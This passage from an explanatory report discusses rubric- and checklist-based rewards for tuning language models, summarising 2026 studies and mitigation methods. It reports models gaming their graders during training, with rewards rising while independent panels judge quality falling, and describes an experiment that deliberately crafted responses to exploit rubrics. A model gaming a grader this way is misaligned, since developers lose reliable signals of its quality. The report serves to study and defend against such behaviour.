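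(100 × 98 + 75 × 90) / 175 = 94.6

The table compares the results with those from the same large grader without a checklist. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Before training | Grader without checklist | Grader with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict | 72.5 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
| IFEval, loose | 75.0 | 73.0 | 77.3 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
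| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

Checklist training was the only method tested that improved results on all five benchmarks, though the gain on strict IFEval was negligible. The gain on AlpacaEval was 2.7 points, or 0.9 with the benchmark's length correction. Checklist scores were worse than Skywork, a specially trained reward model, at picking the better of two responses on RewardBench, but training on Skywork's scores made the model worse at IFEval and FollowBench. A grader's accuracy on existing outputs is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will learn from its scores.

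In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and o3-mini write a rubric for each medical or scientific question, based on a reference answer. In one version of the method, an essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. With one criterion of each kind, a response that misses only the important one earns 2.2 / 2.9 = 0.76. The model being trained writes 16 responses to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

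The best results came from a version in which GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and gave a single score. Compared with training on scores given without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench results, so part of that gain may come from learning what that grader rewards. The smaller gain on the science test is more convincing because the test has fixed answers.

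### Rewards that rise while quality falls

Studies from 2026 used separate graders to look for this problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with either a weak or a strong grader, then had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 apply the same rubrics. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

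| Training grader | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

A grader that agreed with the panel on 83% of ordinary medical verdicts was thus wrong about most of what the model had newly learned by the end of training. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. Wrong credit went about equally often to responses that met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or were merely on the right topic.

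A better grader solved only part of the problem, because the rubrics also had gaps. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

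Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics encouraged this by rewarding additions. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain, and under 9% to correctness or things to avoid. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the weights. The panel consists of models, so people might not share its preference for the original responses.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same divergence on medical questions unlike those used in training. The score from a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% after 240 training steps and then fell, while the score from the training grader, GPT-4o-mini, kept rising to 72%. If Sonnet is consistently stricter, that could explain a gap between the scores, but not why one fell as the other rose. In science, Sonnet's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

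In real training, graders can have several biases at once, which makes it hard to tell what a model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore gave graders known biases to identify when exploitation began.

### Agreement between graders is not protection

Graders can agree because they all overlook the same fault. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, tested this on rubrics from several sources. For each criterion, one model wrote responses meant to score well while violating the criterion's purpose. A second model scored them, and a third, which didn't see the scores, judged whether each high-scoring response violated that purpose. The exploit rate is the share of attempts that succeeded. The table compares it with agreement among three graders, measured by Krippendorff's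 alpha.

| Source of the rubric | Agreement | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 52% |
| PReMISE, first version | 0.53 | 46% |
| PReMISE, reworded | 0.52 | 36% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 30% |

The two rubrics with the highest agreement had very different exploit rates, and the one with the lowest agreement was the hardest to exploit. But Auto-Rubric is an odd case because its criteria applied to only 3% of prompts on average.

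Rewording the rubrics reduced the exploit rate by about ten percentage points with almost no loss of agreement. The edits included stating when a criterion applies, naming what should not earn credit and capping the score when something essential is missing. The rates are approximate because human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the violations that the third model reported. Roy and colleagues didn't train a model on the reworded rubrics, so it is unknown how well the rubrics would resist prolonged tuning.

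### Adding an opposing property

Pairing a property with one that counters it, such as length with the inclusion of important information, removes the easiest ways to cheat. When the model trained by Viswanathan and colleagues began to write overviews of a response instead of the response itself, they added a requirement to every checklist and gave it the maximum weight. It required the response to address the request directly, without unnecessary material, and to suit the context.

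The opposing check has to detect the harm that the first check encourages. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that the models that wrote these criteria didn't anticipate the mistakes that mattered. Anthropic's early tests also didn't detect the harm from the word limit.

In a weighted total, small improvements in one property can outweigh a failure on the opposing property, so the developer should make the opposing property compulsory if it must never fail. For warmth, a suitable opposing property is correcting a user's false belief. The developer should test this with messages from sad users as well as neutral ones.

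### Checks and graders kept out of tuning

Testing a grader on labelled outputs that the developer has set aside shows whether it works on similar outputs, but not how it will perform once tuning has changed the outputs. To find that out, the developer needs to test new outputs from each version with checks that play no part in tuning.

A different grader with the same rubric can reveal the first grader's mistakes but not the rubric's gaps. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel found the gaps only when it judged without the rubric. A developer whose system writes emails could ask a held-out grader "Which of these would you rather receive?" and investigate when the answer contradicts the checks. The second grader may still share the first's weaknesses. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly gave credit about a seventh as many times as GPT-4o-mini, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions.

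Held-out scores are useful for deciding when to stop training. Yang and colleagues' remedy is to drop a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion always earns a reward. In science, dropping half raised the average score Sonnet gave late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%, but that was still 16 points below the method's peak. Without dropping criteria, the score had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping there would have given a better model than training on with half the criteria dropped. Sonnet costs 20 times as much per word as GPT-4o-mini, but a developer needs it only for occasional tests. But using Sonnet to choose the stopping point makes it part of the tuning, so the final result needs another check.

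Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no second grader. They had the model write responses with the rubric in its instructions, then calculated how much less probable the same responses were without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to meet the rubric without being shown it. With the weak grader, the gap stopped narrowing or began to widen midway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, while the training reward kept rising. The method requires access to the model's word probabilities.

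### New outputs and new readers

After tuning, people who review a fresh sample of emails should see the criteria only after they have said whether they would send each email, because the criteria may direct their attention away from a new fault. If people's ratings also guided the tuning, different people should do the review and look up the facts stated in the emails, since tuning can produce emails that rate well because of human weaknesses such as trust in confident wording.

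There is little direct evidence on how well such reviews work, because the 2026 training studies relied mainly on model graders. The Claude Code case gives some support, since Anthropic says that feedback and reproducible examples from users made it possible to find and fix the faults. But Anthropic also says the reports were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, so a developer who waits for complaints may learn of a problem late.

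### Removing one prompt line at a time

If the prompt has changed, the developer can remove each new line in turn and rerun the evaluations. Anthropic identified the word limit this way, and it now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. The set needs to be broad because removing a line exposes the damage it did only if one of the evaluations measures that damage.

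Even sensible-looking additions to a prompt need this test. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added general rules to the prompts of two small models. On a task that required answers with citations from supplied documents, Qwen 2.5 7B passed 26 of 30 cases before the change and 9 after it. But stricter instructions about the output format improved both models' results on extracting data. The exact rates are unreliable because each task had only 30 cases, built from a smaller hand-written set, but the fall from 26 to 9 is too large to dismiss.

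Prompt lines can also interact. Anthropic says that the word limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so adding it to the old prompt might not have revealed the problem. Removing lines one at a time can also miss the problem. If two lines each shorten the text enough to cause the damage, removing either one leaves the other to cause it. With ten new lines, testing each one alone takes 10 runs and testing every pair takes another 45. If that is too many, it makes sense to start with pairs that affect the same property, such as two lines about length.
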